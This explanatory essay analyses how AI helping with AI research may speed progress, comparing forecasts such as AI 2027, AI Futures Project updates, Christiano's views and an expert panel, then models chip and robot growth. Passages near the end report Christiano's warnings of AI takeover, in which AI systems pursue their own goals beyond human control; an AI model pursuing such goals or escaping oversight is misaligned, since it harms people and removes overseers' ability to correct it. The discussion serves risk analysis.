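| Continues as before | 3.75 times | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Grows at half the old rate | 1.9 times | 5.8 times | 1.6 |
| Spending stops rising, hardware still improves | 1.5 times | 7.5 times | 1.8 |
| Stops growing | none | 11.25 times | 2.2 |

Human researchers alone would struggle to make algorithms advance 1.5 times as fast. If research effort has to triple each year for algorithms to improve threefold, it would have to grow 5.2-fold a year to reach that pace. Staff at the leading companies have grown only two- to threefold a year, and slower growth in computing power would also leave fewer chips for experiments. AI systems that do research are the most obvious source of the missing effort.

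The feedback would not have to be self-sustaining to maintain the old pace. In the half-and-half example, outside inputs still supply 75% of that pace, so AI has to supply the other 25%. This requires a feedback strength of 0.25, on a scale where self-sustaining acceleration starts at one. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply a strength of about 0.38. If feedback that strong spread through the industry, it could offset a substantial slowdown in the growth of computing power, and a chart of AI capabilities would still show a straight line.

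Growth in training compute will probably have to slow in 2028. Until then, current trends and self-improvement are partly separate grounds for a forecast. Extending today's capability trends far beyond 2028 means relying on self-improvement or on an unknown new method.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describes four routes by which AI might go from the level of a typical person to outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement. These routes can operate at the same time. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion times as many copies of a given system as they can now. This would not require growth to speed up further, but the capability of the best systems might rise only linearly, or it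 might grow exponentially along with compute.

They say recursive improvement is the one factor that could in principle make capability grow superexponentially, but they do not predict that it will. As in the standard model, the result depends on whether AI's help with research grows faster than the difficulty of research. If AI's contribution grows by 50% a year and difficulty by 40%, the balance shifts in favour of acceleration by only 7% in the first year, but by a factor of two over ten years. If the two rates are swapped, progress halves over the same period. In the first year, nobody could tell the two cases apart using data as noisy as METR's.

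### Which view the 2026 data favour

The evidence from Anthropic fits Christiano's argument best. Progress sped up there while AI was still mostly assisting people, so partial automation seems to have produced partial acceleration. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a weak AI to achieve nothing by self-improvement, and compared it to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. But he was imagining an AI working on its own code, and hundreds of engineers can make use of AI abilities that would be too weak alone.

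A smooth start doesn't rule out a threshold later, when AI no longer needs those engineers. Several years' worth of progress within weeks, at one company and without a matching increase in computing power, would be evidence of a break. Nothing published in 2026 shows such a jump. The acceleration has been much clearer in Anthropic's internal models than in the best public scores on Epoch AI's index, which have stayed close to their trend since 2024. This gap might be an early sign of the concentrated lead that Yudkowsky expected, or only the usual delay before companies release their models.

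The data are much less helpful in deciding whether feedback or a new method caused the speedup, because most of METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Comparing companies in 2027 should help. If developers with weaker internal models speed up by a similar factor after adopting Anthropic's training methods, the methods probably explain most of the 2026 speedup. If those developers instead fall further behind, feedback becomes the better explanation.

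## How much published forecasts rest on the feedback

The best-known forecasts of rapid AI progress rely partly on measured trends and partly on feedback from AI helping with AI research. A reader who doubts the feedback needs to know how much later the forecast date would be without it. Forecasters rarely publish that figure, but their models and the changes in their dates allow some rough estimates.

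### The two halves of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future in detail. In the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level around the middle of the year. Superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) arrives by early 2028.

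The authors later said that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their median dates, by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The two can differ because AI might arrive decades later than expected but could not arrive much earlier. In an online discussion, Lifland put the chance of AI with general human-level ability by 2027 at 20 to 25%, and said that Kokotajlo's estimate had been 50%.

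The first half of the forecast extends METR's time horizon trend to estimate when AI will automate coding. The forecasters adjusted the trend's seven-month doubling time for three possibilities: it might already have fallen to about four months, later doublings might be shorter still, and AI that could not yet replace programmers might already be speeding up research. Only the third is feedback. One of the forecasters has also said that the story was nearly finished before METR published its trend, so the trend was used more to check the dates than to set them.

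The second half runs from automated coding to superintelligence. It depends on a research multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's AI research as a whole goes than it would without AI. At a multiplier of five, a year's progress takes about ten weeks. In late 2024, four researchers at leading companies told the forecasters that AI had made their companies' research about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

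The final months of *AI 2027* rest almost entirely on the feedback. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI had raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, it would be five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario therefore reaches 1.7 in about April 2027, and superintelligence follows in less than a year. If superintelligence would take ten years without feedback, progress would have to average about 13 times the old pace to reach it in nine months.

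### A curve that hardly depends on where it starts

In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the calculation behind the first half. The forecasters had given substantial weight to a superexponential curve for the time horizon, and titotal objected that such a curve gives about the same date for automated coding almost regardless of what AI can do today.

Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and infinitely many of them take only 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. For a finite number k:

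time for k doublings = 40 × (1 − 0.9^k) months

The table applies this to a target of 2,000 hours, or one working year, starting in February 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. The other rows show what the curve would have predicted if AI had been far less capable.

| Horizon in February 2025 | Doublings needed | Date if every doubling takes four months | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
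|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | October 2028 | mid-2027 |
| 1 minute | 17 | October 2030 | late 2027 |
| 1 second | 23 | September 2032 | early 2028 |
| 1 microsecond | 43 | May 2039 | mid-2028 |

A system that could manage only tasks that take a millionth of a second would reach tasks that take a working year about twelve months after a system that could already manage an hour. This is not an arithmetic error, because any curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date behaves this way. But it means that METR's measurements of present ability hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on how long the first doubling takes and how quickly later doublings shrink. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the one before, instead of 10%, the date in the first row moves from mid-2027 to around the end of 2027.

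There is a reasonable argument that doubling times must shorten eventually. People can keep working on projects of almost any length, so AI that fully matched them would have no finite time horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches that point. This does not suggest that doubling times had begun to shorten by 2025. Later data are compatible with milder shortening. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 lie between the 24 hours predicted by steady four-month doublings and the 56 hours predicted if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

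Some of the speed in *AI 2027* therefore came from the shape of the curve, rather than from the measured trend or the feedback. In the first row of the table, that shape brings the date forward by well over a year without any AI helping with research.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers the whole path from coding to superintelligence. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding completely. So the first half of *AI 2027* had also depended partly on feedback, not only on a trend.

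The new model still used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute automated coding would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) conceded much of titotal's point when it said this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend in time horizons is superexponential, which can make their predictions differ vastly.

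Some forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from the speed-up, because a factor of one means no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. Engineers are then twice as fast after one doubling, three times as fast after two, and five times as fast after three. The method has the practical advantage of measuring help with real work. But it also makes it harder to separate trend from feedback in forecasts, because the trend it extends is the growth of AI's help with making AI.

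By then, the forecast dates had begun to move earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved Lifland's median for automated coding from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved by a similar amount. One reason was METR's revised set of tasks, so the change partly reflected a new estimate of the trend. The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the group's earliest, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

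### The November 2026 update

METR's study of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts much more. METR's estimates imply that AI alone had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November. In an earlier review of the scenario, the forecasters had found that AI was helping with research only 17% as much as they had predicted for that point.

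After the study, everyone in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median had been about 2030. The group gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues reached their dates by several methods, which treat feedback differently. Some of these methods use "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

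| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | AI's help with research |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | stays at its present level |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 | adds no further speed |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | grows along its recent trend |
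| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 | grows, but adds no further speed |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | grows and speeds up progress |

Further feedback brings the date forward by less than the full five to seven months between February and the summer of 2027. Part of that gap arises because the runs that match METR's estimate usually start with better research taste, about that of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the full model's date moved later.

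None of the simple methods shows what would happen without feedback, because they all start from a pace that AI has already raised. METR's estimates allow a rough correction to the research-taste method. They imply that Anthropic would move about 1.6 or 1.7 times more slowly without AI's present help. The superhuman AI researcher would then arrive in 13 to 17 months, between December 2027 and April 2028, rather than in eight to ten months, in July or September 2027. If the rest of the method is right, AI could take over AI research soon even without the help it gives now, and the feedback would matter most after that.

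### The trend in research taste

The rest of the method may be wrong, because research taste is much harder to measure than task length. In the group's model, taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. An AI system that started with the taste of a median researcher would match roughly the best researcher in 740 after one such year. METR's tests of judgment don't suggest improvement that fast.

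ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed this assumption in a model built with an AI system's help. It divides taste into two skills. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, and companies can train AI to do this because each large run gives a clear result. The other is knowing whether a better score reflects something of real value, which takes slow and expensive tests in the world. If the second skill improves by only half a standard deviation a year at the 2025 pace, AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives in February 2029. If it improves by three, like the first, the date is June 2027.

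If one of the necessary skills improves six times more slowly, the result comes only 20 months later, because accelerating progress elsewhere makes up for much of the difference. The model is one blogger's exercise, and it weakens the feedback without removing it. But it identifies an assumption that could move the forecast by more than a year and that nobody has measured well.

A second uncertain assumption is how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, and reads the AI Futures model as requiring about eight times. Anthropic claimed it would take about 40 times, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it observed. If the pace of progress rises as a constant power of researchers' speed, a fourfold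 gain makes progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess, 1.6 times in the AI Futures model and 1.3 times on Anthropic's figure. People can therefore agree about how much AI helps each researcher but disagree about whether an explosion is near.

### How much depends on METR

The November forecasts also rely on METR's estimate and so share all its weaknesses. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. METR, however, is confident that training compute was not the cause.

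When an observation is very unlikely under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. To raise the probability that the acceleration is real from 4% to even odds, the evidence has to be 24 times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. METR's noisy index would not do that alone, though its redacted evidence might. The AI Futures group instead kept only the runs that agree with METR, so its result estimates when the superhuman researcher would arrive if METR is right. The group looked for the error in its old model but reached no strong conclusion, so it is hard to know which of that model's other results to trust.

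thezvi thinks the group was right to move its dates earlier but went too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that METR mostly confirmed what the companies had been reporting, so forecasters should have made much of the change months earlier.

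*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that the November forecasts tend to merge. Davidson updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, because AI is already better at it than he had realised and is improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an explosion afterwards. A doubled pace of progress without a matching rise in compute is evidence against the view that scarce compute prevents AI researchers from speeding up progress at all, but compute could still hold them back later, when they worked much faster. The best algorithms may also depend on larger training runs.

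His distinction affects the dates, because a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 leads to superintelligence in 2028 only if the feedback then keeps accelerating progress. One of the group's methods, a simple model by Davidson, gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

### Christiano's one-in-three chance

Paul Christiano's forecast is as early as the AI Futures group's, but it doesn't come from a published model. In the interview that thezvi summarises, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. That is just below the low end of the AI Futures group's range for the probability that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. He also put the risk of losing control of AI in the next year well above 10% if developers proceed at full speed.

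He said he had recently moved his forecast earlier because of how well AI now performs on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of evidence from Anthropic and METR that the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled in six to 12 months. He stressed that the pace doubled even though improvements were already getting harder to find and experiments already had to compete for compute. That is a good reply to the claim that those obstacles must cancel the benefit of AI researchers. Like Davidson's similar point, however, it covers only the obstacles that Anthropic has met so far.

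His main worry is that as AI automates its own development, the quantity and quality of research labour will rise rapidly. He thinks this could produce ten years of AI progress in one. At twice the pace before AI helped, a year brings two years' worth of progress. If the pace keeps doubling every 12 months from there, the next year brings about three years' worth, and if it doubles every six months, a little over four. To reach ten, the pace would have to double about every three months, ending the year nearly 30 times as fast as before AI helped. The recent acceleration would therefore have to speed up. Superintelligence might need much less than ten years of ordinary progress, in which case a smaller increase would be enough.

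Christiano gave three public lectures in November on the danger of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. He said that no quantitative model or set of comparable events can give a probability of takeover, so any number is a subjective opinion. His one-in-three figure for superintelligence also seems to be a subjective opinion. He thinks the risk of takeover is high within three years, and that much of that risk comes after the first year.

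His earliest dates are unusual even among people who worry about the same dangers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of them think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, and calls the idea that AI could overthrow a government by May 2027 an outlier.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events), and their forecasts are much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

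Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. The definition also requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date until years after AI had taken over programming and AI research.

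The panel's definition of AGI explains some of the gap between the panel's dates and a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, since that milestone concerns only one occupation. It does not explain the gap with the AI Futures group's other milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. That milestone is at least roughly as demanding as the panel's AGI, and the group gives it a 35 to 65% chance before 2028, so the two sides also disagree about how soon AI will become that capable.

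The panel answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's study. Its members' recent record also gives some reason to expect earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd underestimated it too. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

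That record is stronger evidence about the next year or two than about 2050. A forecaster can underestimate AI's test scores and still be right that it will take decades to outperform good professionals everywhere. Naam argues that the AI Futures group erred in the opposite direction, and that *AI 2027* overstated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold error is about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. By itself, it would delay a forecast for 2027 only until about 2029. Naam's data would support a date of 2050 only if they also showed that real-world ability keeps growing much more slowly than benchmark scores.

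The panel's median summarises many people's judgments, not the output of a single model, so nobody can tell how much it depends on feedback. Some members may expect no feedback, and others may expect it to arrive late or run into obstacles. The table compares the forecasts and lists details the forecasters have not published as unknown.

| Forecast | Date | Trend used | Feedback assumed | What remains without feedback |
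|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | superintelligence by early 2028, in the most likely case | time horizon, with doublings that may shorten | begins before coding is automated, then dominates | automated coding later, by an unknown amount; superintelligence unknown |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | automated coding in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | time horizon as effective compute grows | weaker than in *AI 2027* before coding is automated | unknown |
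| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | automated coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | the same, with METR's revised tasks | size unknown | unknown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | research taste, automation levels and speed-ups | 1.7-fold now and rising | July 2027 to mid-2028 with no further acceleration; about December 2027 to April 2028 by rough calculation if present help is removed too |
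| ronbodkin, November 2026 | all white-collar work in February 2029 | research taste, with one skill improving slowly | weaker than in the AI Futures model | unknown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | research performance and the doubled pace at Anthropic | strong and growing | unknown |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

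## From capable AI to a changed world

Most published forecasts predict when AI will gain certain abilities, not when people's lives will change. A change as large as the one since 1500 would have to reach farms, factories, hospitals and homes. AI might design a better water pump in a minute, but people or robots would still have to mine the metal, make the pump and install it. The delay between capable AI and a changed world therefore depends on how fast the machines that do physical work can multiply and how fast people and organisations adopt AI.

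### Chips that pay for more chips

AI can help expand its own hardware as well as improve its software. 80,000 Hours describes a feedback loop in which an AI company sells the work its models do and spends the revenue on chips. With twice as many chips, it can run twice as many copies of its models and also train better models, whose work customers will pay more for. If a chip that costs $2 an hour to run could do a skilled office worker's job, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Companies would then buy every chip that factories could make, and would use their AI workers to design better chips and produce more of them.

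Recent growth is consistent with such a loop. Leading AI companies have expanded their computing power three- to fourfold a year, while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold. 80,000 Hours estimates that each past doubling of investment in chips yielded roughly five times as much computing power, a more cautious figure than transistor counts alone would give. But AI revenue does not yet cover the cost of the chips. By Wiblin's figures, AI capital spending in 2026 is roughly three times the annualized revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic will have by December. Investors and the older businesses of large technology companies supply much of the difference, so spending could fall sharply if investors or those companies lost confidence.

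AI companies also started with a large reserve of chip-making capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. It reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, doubling about every five months. 80,000 Hours gives a much slower rate, about one doubling a year. But companies can divert each factory only once. After that, the chip industry could probably sustain growth of 1.7-fold a year, which would double computing power every 16 months.

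The slowest step is building chip factories, which takes four to five years. Fast growth is still possible, but the industry would have to build far ahead of demand. To double output every year with a four-year construction time, it would always need 15 times its current capacity under construction. At 20% growth, it needs only about as much under construction as it already has. AI can speed up chip design much more easily than it can persuade someone to start that many factories before the customers exist.

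Electricity would become a problem too. AI data centres use about 1% of the world's supply, according to 80,000 Hours. If that amount doubled every year and chips became no more efficient, AI would need more power in seven years than the whole world generates today.

### Robots that build robots

Chips alone can increase only the supply of non-physical work. 80,000 Hours expects the gains to taper off once everyone has the equivalent of a hundred experts checking every small decision, because another chip would then earn less than it cost to make. Robots able to do most physical jobs could remove this limit, and could also help build solar panels, chip factories and more robots.

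In today's economy, owners can spend their profits on more machines but not on creating more workers, and a factory twice the size doesn't produce twice as much with the same staff. If owners could build workers as well, doubling everything would roughly double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. The robot economy would then grow at a steady rate:

yearly growth = (share of output reinvested × yearly output / cost of equipment) − share of equipment that wears out

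Suppose that a robot and its share of the factories, mines and power plants together cost $40,000 and produce goods worth $30,000 a year. If owners reinvest 60% of this output and 15% of the equipment wears out each year, the robot economy grows by 30% a year and doubles every 2.6 years. If the equipment costs half as much, growth rises to 75% and the doubling time falls to 15 months. These figures are invented, but the 30% growth rate matches a result by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. 80,000 Hours reports that they used a standard economic model, in which total output grows by 30% a year if general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000 each.

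If output grew 30% a year, it would rise two-hundredfold in 20 years, roughly as much as it has grown since 1500. Growth would speed up if robots and AI also improved the technology they used. If the first doubling took 2.6 years and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the same rise would take about 15 years.

The robot workforce in the asteroid scenario from Second Thoughts doubles faster, once a year for the first decade. At that rate, it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 years. Total output would rise much less at first, because people would still be producing most of it. The table is based on the assumptions that robots start out doing 1% as much work as people and that output is proportional to the work done.

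| Years from the start | Robots' work compared with people's | Total output, with people alone as 1 | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 1.1 | 4% |
| 5 | 32% | 1.3 | 14% |
| 7 | 1.3 times | 2.3 | 39% |
| 10 | 10 times | 11 | 84% |
| 14 | 164 times | 165 | 99% |

If robots initially produce about 1% of total output and their number doubles every year, a hundredfold rise in robots only doubles output, and output takes a little over 14 years to rise two-hundredfold. For the first three years, economic growth would look no more than unusually good, even though the number of robots would be growing at the same rate as at the end. For output to rise two-hundredfold within 20 years from the same starting point, robots would have to double at least every 17 months.

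The start could be quicker if existing industry switched to making robots, as American car factories switched to military aircraft in the Second World War. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the same factories could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year. A robot that worked 160 hours a week would work as many hours as four full-time employees, so about 900 million robots could match the hours of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Converted car factories could build that many in nine years at the low estimate, or in less than a year at the high one.

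But nobody would convert a car industry to make robots that couldn't do the work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Erdil predicted that during 2027 AI would learn to control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Robots would have to be far more capable than that to build a chip factory.

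No one knows how short the doubling time could eventually become. It depends on how long it takes to reproduce everything the robots rely on, including solar panels and chip factories. 80,000 Hours points out that a fruit fly can copy its brain and body in about a week, so fast reproduction is physically possible. The comparison is rather generous, because robots would have to start with ore rather than ripe fruit. Physical limits on the total number of robots are much less of a constraint. Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought think that energy would run short before materials, and that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. A population of one billion could double almost 17 times before reaching that number.

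All of this requires AI and robots that can replace ordinary workers, but not superintelligence. A reader of Second Thoughts argued that robots could even reproduce themselves without being as adaptable as people. 80,000 Hours expects the chip and robot loops to take five to 20 years without much help from self-improving software. Doubling times between four and 17 months would produce about the same range.

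### Growth from ordinary work

Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work, not research. The makeup of the workforce gives this view some support. The world has about 10 million scientists, or roughly one in every 350 workers, so AI that did only their jobs would directly replace very little labour. Any larger effect would have to come from discoveries that other people manufactured and used. AI that did ordinary jobs would add to output directly, and owners could use the extra output to buy more chips and robots.

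Scientists matter more than their number suggests, however, because everyone can use a discovery. 80,000 Hours describes a possible technological explosion in which hundreds of millions of AI researchers join human researchers. Forethought estimates that this could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

A transformation needs automation of both ordinary work and research, because the change since 1500 brought new kinds of goods as well as more output. Automating ordinary work could make the economy large enough, but new goods and medicines would have to come from research. Most of that research would be in biology, materials and energy rather than AI. It would be slower than software research because it would need laboratories, test equipment and time to observe results.

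Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still doubts that self-improving software will soon be the main source of AI progress. He gives a 10 to 20% chance that within three years AI will make something like ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed stock of chips more efficiently. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and the two disagree much more about the next three years than about the next twenty. According to Patel, both think even the lower probability is high enough that society needs a plan.

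Epoch AI's GATE model is the most detailed attempt to calculate what happens without a software explosion. It starts with AI that can do 10% of economically important tasks. Companies reinvest in computer hardware, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more hardware. 80,000 Hours reports that, with the default settings, output doubles within five years and is by then growing by 20% a year. After 15 years, output is 30 times its starting level and growing by 50% a year. If growth then stayed at 50%, output would reach 200 times its starting level about 20 years after the start.

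The model has 500 billion AI workers after 15 years, about 140 for every human worker today. Output rises only 30-fold, so the model already accounts for diminishing returns to extra workers. Its assumption that more hardware will keep allowing AI to do new tasks is more doubtful. If AI could do only half of all tasks, because the others needed better robots or were legally reserved for people, more chips would do little to raise output. 80,000 Hours says that growth remains very fast when researchers add further frictions to the model, but frictions that slow automation are different from tasks that AI can never do.

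Most economists remain sceptical about explosive growth, and financial markets do not seem to be pricing it in. According to 80,000 Hours, economists are sceptical because they usually model AI as a tool that helps workers, while models in which robots replace workers almost always produce explosive growth. This is a fair account of the disagreement, but it does not settle it. A model that assumes complete replacement can show what would follow from it, but cannot show whether engineers can build such robots.

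People also ask who would buy all this output if AI took their jobs. 80,000 Hours replies that wages would first rise in the jobs AI could not yet do. It adds that more than half of Americans have a net worth over $100,000 and would gain from rising asset prices, and that governments already tax about a quarter of GDP and redistribute most of it. This growth might not depend on household spending for some years, because companies would use so much of the output to build more chips and robots.

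### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that all of these forecasts overestimate how quickly people adopt new technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies build products with it. Individuals and organisations then decide to adopt the products, and use gradually spreads through the economy as people reorganise their work. Self-improving AI directly speeds up only the first stage, so Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

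AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence and tries to answer it. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still use statistical methods that are decades old, largely because nobody can be sure that a more complex system will be safe. A sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic, for example, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

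They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop, as better software let them drive in more places and collect more data. But this took more than two decades, because each round of testing on public roads could safely be only somewhat larger than the last. AI that tries to find new medicines or better economic policies will similarly need experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers expand those experiments very quickly.

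AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users, not the most cautious institutions, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient right away. In one survey, 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a third found that 51% of government employees used AI several times a week or more. Language models are so general, and so similar to a human assistant, that people can use them without new equipment or much training.

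These surveys, from 2024 and 2025, show that AI can bypass slow institutions, but they measure how many people use AI, not how much it changes their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite more useful figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, and it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that AI made people about 25% more productive during the hours when they used it. If it did the same for every working hour in the economy, output would rise by 25% once and then stop rising. Today's AI is much better, but even if an assistant tripled everyone's output, the number of human workers would still limit total output. Faster adoption of assistants therefore can't transform the world by itself. AI has to replace workers, so that companies can increase the amount of labour by building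 more chips and robots.

AI Futures Project answers the example of self-driving cars by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only 10 or 20 hours of practice. AI needs far more data, but there is no reason to think that it always will. This is a good reply to the claim that learning must be slow, but it is less convincing about the time needed to prove that a technology is safe or effective. Even if AI could learn to drive in an hour, regulators would want evidence that it seldom kills anyone, and measuring such rare events requires observing a very large number of journeys. Similarly, an AI-designed drug meant to help patients live five years longer needs a five-year trial unless regulators accept an earlier sign that it works.

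More importantly, AI Futures Project thinks adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters most. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and can start using a new one immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would hardly delay self-improvement. The group admits factories are harder, but expects very capable AI to help overcome the practical and bureaucratic obstacles. Second Thoughts similarly thinks regulation and worries about jobs will hold AI back only for a while. In its asteroid scenario, robots build an industry where nobody lives nearby to object or has a job that could be lost.

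Adoption also matters less for some dangers than for the benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect both to come mainly from deployed AI, but Christiano disagrees. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his argument that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling. If such a system took over, it could change how everyone lives even if no company had bought it.

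### The evidence from revenue

Revenue is a better test of adoption than surveys, because customers rarely keep paying for something they do not use. Wiblin estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will have combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026. That is very high for products that barely existed four years earlier, and it fits AI Futures Project's view that spending on AI is growing faster than it did for most earlier technologies. But it is less than 0.2% of world output. Revenue somewhat understates AI use, because the price of a given level of capability keeps falling, but an industry of this size cannot yet have changed much of the economy.

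In his November interview with Christiano, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if the pace of AI progress had doubled. If each extra point on the capabilities index multiplied revenue by the same factor, gaining points twice as fast would square the factor by which revenue grows each year. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025, so growth should have risen towards 22-fold a year. Instead it slowed, so each additional point was raising revenue by a smaller percentage than before.

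Part of the explanation may be that the doubling is real but does not apply widely. METR's estimate covers one company and includes models that customers could not buy. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include models from other companies. An acceleration of 1.4 times should have raised revenue growth only to about ninefold a year. The acceleration may also be smaller on the less clear-cut work that many customers need done.

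A shortage of chips could also slow revenue growth. Total computing power for AI grows about threefold a year, so a company that earned the same amount from every chip could only triple its revenue each year. The rise in chip rents during 2026 partly supports this explanation, since rents would be unlikely to rise if AI companies had more chips than they needed to serve their customers. However, companies also rent chips to train models, so high rents do not prove that customers want more AI than they can get.

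The earlier growth is also a poor baseline, because a company that starts by selling to programmers, who can check AI's work quickly and often choose their own tools, should expect later customers to be harder to win. Slower growth in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI has stopped becoming more useful, and better evidence that economic effects don't automatically keep pace with benchmark scores.

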